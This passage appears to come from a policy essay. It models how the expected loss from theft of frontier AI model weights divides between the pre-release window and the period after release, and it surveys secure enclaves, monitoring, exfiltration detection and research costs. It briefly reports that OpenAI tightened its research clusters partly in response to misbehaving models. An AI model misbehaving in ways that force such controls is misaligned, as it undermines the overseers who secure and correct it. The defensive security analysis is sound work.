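- r is the monthly risk of theft after release, divided by the monthly risk before it.

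Suppose a thief takes the weights t months after the window opens. For the remaining G − t months of the window, the thief has a model that the public cannot use, so each month counts in full. For the next L months, the public can use the model, but the thief's alternative has not caught up. An account would already give the thief a share a of the value, so each of these months counts as 1 − a. The theft is therefore worth (G − t) + (1 − a)L.

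If the theft is equally likely at any time in the window, G − t averages G/2. Multiplying the average value of a theft by the G months of exposure gives the expected loss in the window:

G × [G/2 + (1 − a)L] = G²/2 + (1 − a)GL

After release, the value of a theft falls steadily from (1 − a)L to zero, so it averages half of (1 − a)L. Multiplying this by the L months of exposure and the relative risk r gives the expected loss after release:

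r × L × (1 − a)L/2 = r(1 − a)L²/2

The table applies these formulas to five illustrative cases. The losses are in relative units.

| Case | G | L | a | r | Loss in the window | Loss after release | Window's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| Theft three times as likely after release | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 13.5 | 37% |
| Thief further behind | 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 24.5 | 40% |
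| Account gives half the value | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| Window as long as GPT-4's | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 45.5 | 4.5 | 91% |

The answer depends heavily on the thief. If an account would serve a rival company just as well as the weights, *a* is 1 and the whole loss falls in the window. For an army that needs a private copy and is seven months behind, *a* is close to 0, so 60% of the loss it could cause comes after release. Release therefore makes the least difference to the thieves best able to steal weights.

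The window's share of the loss can be misleading because the two periods differ in length. When the thief is seven months behind, the window accounts for only 40% of the loss, but it lasts just two of the nine months. The loss is 8 units for each month of the window and averages 3.5 units per month after release. If the monthly risk of theft is the same in both periods, the ratio of these averages is 2 + G/[(1 − a)L], which is always above 2. A month of protection before release is therefore worth more than twice as much as an average month afterwards, unless release makes theft much more likely.

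The next table divides the starting case into months. The model comes out at the end of month 2.

| Month | Loss with equal risk | Loss with triple risk after release |
|---|---|---|
| 1, before release | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2, before release | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3, after release | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 4, after release | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 5, after release | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With equal risk, the loss falls steadily through launch, while with triple risk, the month after launch is the most dangerous. In either case, the developer should not relax its security on release day.

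Moving security effort away from released models can increase the total expected loss, which is 12.5 in the starting case. Suppose the developer moves so many people to its unreleased model that the risk of theft halves before release but doubles afterwards. The loss is then 4 + 9 = 13. If the risk after release rises by only 50%, the loss is 4 + 6.75 = 10.75, and the move is worthwhile.

Nobody knows the value of r. A released model probably has more copies on servers, while an unreleased one probably has more people and programs that can read its weights, so r could be above or below 1. Records of past thefts do not help estimate it, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, evidently not counting the leaks of LLaMA and Miqu.

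The model also makes several assumptions that may be wrong:

- **Harm is proportional to the months of advantage.** If a thief could do most of the damage within a few weeks, late thefts would be nearly as harmful as early ones, and more of the loss would fall after release.
- **The thief can use the weights immediately.** If getting them to run takes three months, the whole loss in the starting case falls in the window.
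- **The risk is steady within each period.** A thief who already has access might wait for the best checkpoint, which would probably make the end of the window especially risky.
- **Release gives the public the whole model.** This is untrue of GPT-6 Astra, whose most advanced cyber functions only selected users get. For those functions, the window stays open after launch.
- **Theft of weights is the only danger.** Delaney and Acharya also worry that a saboteur could corrupt an internal model that helps to train its successors, which is another reason for early protection.

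If the developer never releases the model but other companies' public models match it after two months, the total loss in the starting case remains 12.5. All of that loss falls in the window, because the window then lasts until the thief's alternative has caught up.

### Patient attackers and slow construction

A spy may get into a company's network long before there is a model worth stealing. The strongest attackers RAND considers spend years on an operation and can use software flaws that nobody else knows about. RAND cites an earlier study that found such flaws stayed unknown to outsiders for a median of five years after an exploit developer found them. Chinese hackers acquired and used one flaw, called EpMe, at least four years before its discovery. If a company tightens security only when a model becomes useful, an intruder may already have the passwords of the people making the changes.

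This is a strong argument against temporary measures, but a weaker one against a permanent, separate environment for the riskiest models. An intruder who controls an ordinary office computer would still have to get into the weight enclave, where only tested and signed code can run. But the separation fails if the same administrator accounts control both networks. The company must also build the enclave, which can take years, before it trains the model.

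Thiergart and colleagues warn that the measures in their SL5 draft "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". Even the six-month switch they hope to make possible would be too slow in the starting case. A company that began it when the window opened could finish four months after release, one month after the thief's advantage ended. Delaney and Acharya, who argue for protecting internal models, acknowledge that a company cannot buy good security quickly.

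A developer can avoid this problem by building the secure environment once and moving successive models into it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, proposes that the US government lead such an effort over two to three years. Nevo wants the country to have the option of using the highest security level without requiring every developer to use it immediately.

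Small prototype facilities would come first. They would run finished models but not pretrain new ones, and could serve as "emergency" secure facilities for models found to be critical only after training. Full-scale data centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with private partners.

An emergency facility is only a partial solution, because training will have left checkpoints elsewhere. Moving the final model would do little good if a thief could still copy a nearly identical version from the old cluster. But the facility would help protect a model that staff will use for months, particularly if the developer deletes the old copies or takes them offline.

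Government help may also be necessary because developers do not suffer all the harm a theft causes. Nevo points out that a foreign power could plant a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in an AI system for wartime use without reducing the developer's peacetime profits. A developer that spends heavily on security when its competitors do not may also fall behind them. Covino and Delaney argued in The Cipher Brief that AI companies cannot secure their internal models without government help.

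### Released models and overlapping windows

A released model is still worth stealing as long as the thief has no alternative as good. In the starting case, 36% of the expected loss comes after release, and this share rises to 63% if release triples the monthly risk. A developer that focused security only on the window would leave that loss unaddressed.

But some protections suit released models especially well. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's answers to make it harder for a thief to smuggle the weights out in them. This is meant to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, and to help a developer move from SL3 to SL4. A measure like this would reduce r, making it safer to put additional effort into unreleased models.

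Developers would do better to relax protection once anyone can download an equally capable model than on launch day. The European code of practice already ends its weight-security duties at a similar point. Kimi K3.1 Pro took only about two months to match Claude Fable 5.1's general score. But a matching general score isn't enough reason to relax protection, because open models may take longer to catch up in cybersecurity, and the developer may be using the same base model to build a successor.

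Another difficulty is that a company that releases models often may always have one in the window. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 by 11 November. If each model spent two months in the window and Fable 5.2 came out on 11 November, Anthropic had at least one of them in the window for all but about three weeks between 9 June and 11 November. Internal models such as Model 2 would probably fill that gap.

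Such a company can still save money by limiting the strictest protection to a few models and the systems that hold them, but not by raising security for a few weeks and then lowering it again. A permanent secure environment suits this selective protection well. New models enter it before they become useful, and old ones leave when public alternatives have caught up. A permanent environment also avoids the disruption of repeatedly changing how everybody works.

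### The cost to research

The newest model is usually the one researchers most want to use, so strict protection affects some of the company's most valuable work. OpenAI's experience in summer 2026 gives an idea of how much such protection can hinder that work.

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the other jobs one by one, some of which needed changes before they could resume. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first because the stricter rules would otherwise have delayed research meant to make the models safer. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

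OpenAI had to redesign its environment while people were already using it, which probably made the disruption worse. It was responding to misbehaving models as well as the danger of theft. Its experience therefore does not show how disruptive a planned, permanent secure environment would be.

Experts also disagree about whether some controls are worth the burden. Some experts interviewed by RAND thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to perhaps a few dozen or fewer. Others thought this was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Some considered egress limits very useful and easy to work with, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

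In response to the dispute over access, RAND proposes giving researchers better interfaces, so that many people can use the model but very few can copy it.

Delaney and Acharya note that strict security could also make it harder to recruit people used to Silicon Valley's open culture. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends surveying staff about the restrictions they could accept and offering support such as counselling and flexible working. It also recommends that companies commit together, so that careful developers do not lose ground to careless ones. But Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could keep small companies out of the market. Limiting the strictest rules to the riskiest models would reduce that problem, because many small developers would have none.

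### Measures for one model and measures for all

How far a developer can concentrate its security effort depends on the measures it uses. It can easily give one model its own encryption keys, but when it vets an administrator, it has to consider every model that person can access. The table sorts the main measures by whether a developer can apply them to a single model.

| Measure | Can the developer aim it at one model? |
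|---|---|
| Shorter list of people and programs that can read the weights | Yes |
| Separate storage and encryption keys | Yes |
| Closer monitoring of the model's use | Yes |
| Egress limit | Yes, if the model has its own servers |
| Isolated environment | Yes, but the company must build it in advance |
| Vetting staff | Partly, because many people work on several models |
| Confidential computing | Partly, because it needs suitable chips but can then protect selected models |
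| Secure logins, devices and software suppliers | No, these protect the whole company |
| Testing by simulated attackers and plans for responding to incidents | Partly, but most of the benefit is shared |
| Sharing information about threats, and deterring foreign states | No, these protect the whole industry |

OpenAI used both kinds of measure in August 2026. It monitored all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it extended this monitoring to any use of the model with tools. It required the strictest security for Astra, but applied the same rules to other cybersecurity work. It also removed vulnerable shared services and reduced permanent access rights, which made the research environment safer for every model in it.

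None of the ten priorities ranked most important in *AI Security Priorities* is specific to unreleased models. More than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society helped to produce the ranking. They put a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage first, and sharing information about threats and incidents second. Confidential computing came fourth, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights came eighth. The experts were ranking broad areas of work rather than deciding which models to protect first, so their ranking is not evidence against differential security.

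Methods are especially hard to protect one model at a time because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a company cannot isolate them the way it can isolate a file of weights. A researcher who works on the secret model on Monday and a public one on Tuesday brings the same knowledge to both.

RAND generally recommends putting mature controls in place at one security level before paying for the next. A company that may soon need a much higher level should meanwhile start on whatever takes years to build. An expensive enclave for one model is a poor first purchase if the company's ordinary logins and devices are weak, because a thief can use those weaknesses to reach the people who run the enclave. The company can still give its riskiest model separate keys and a shorter access list right away, since both are cheap and require no new building.
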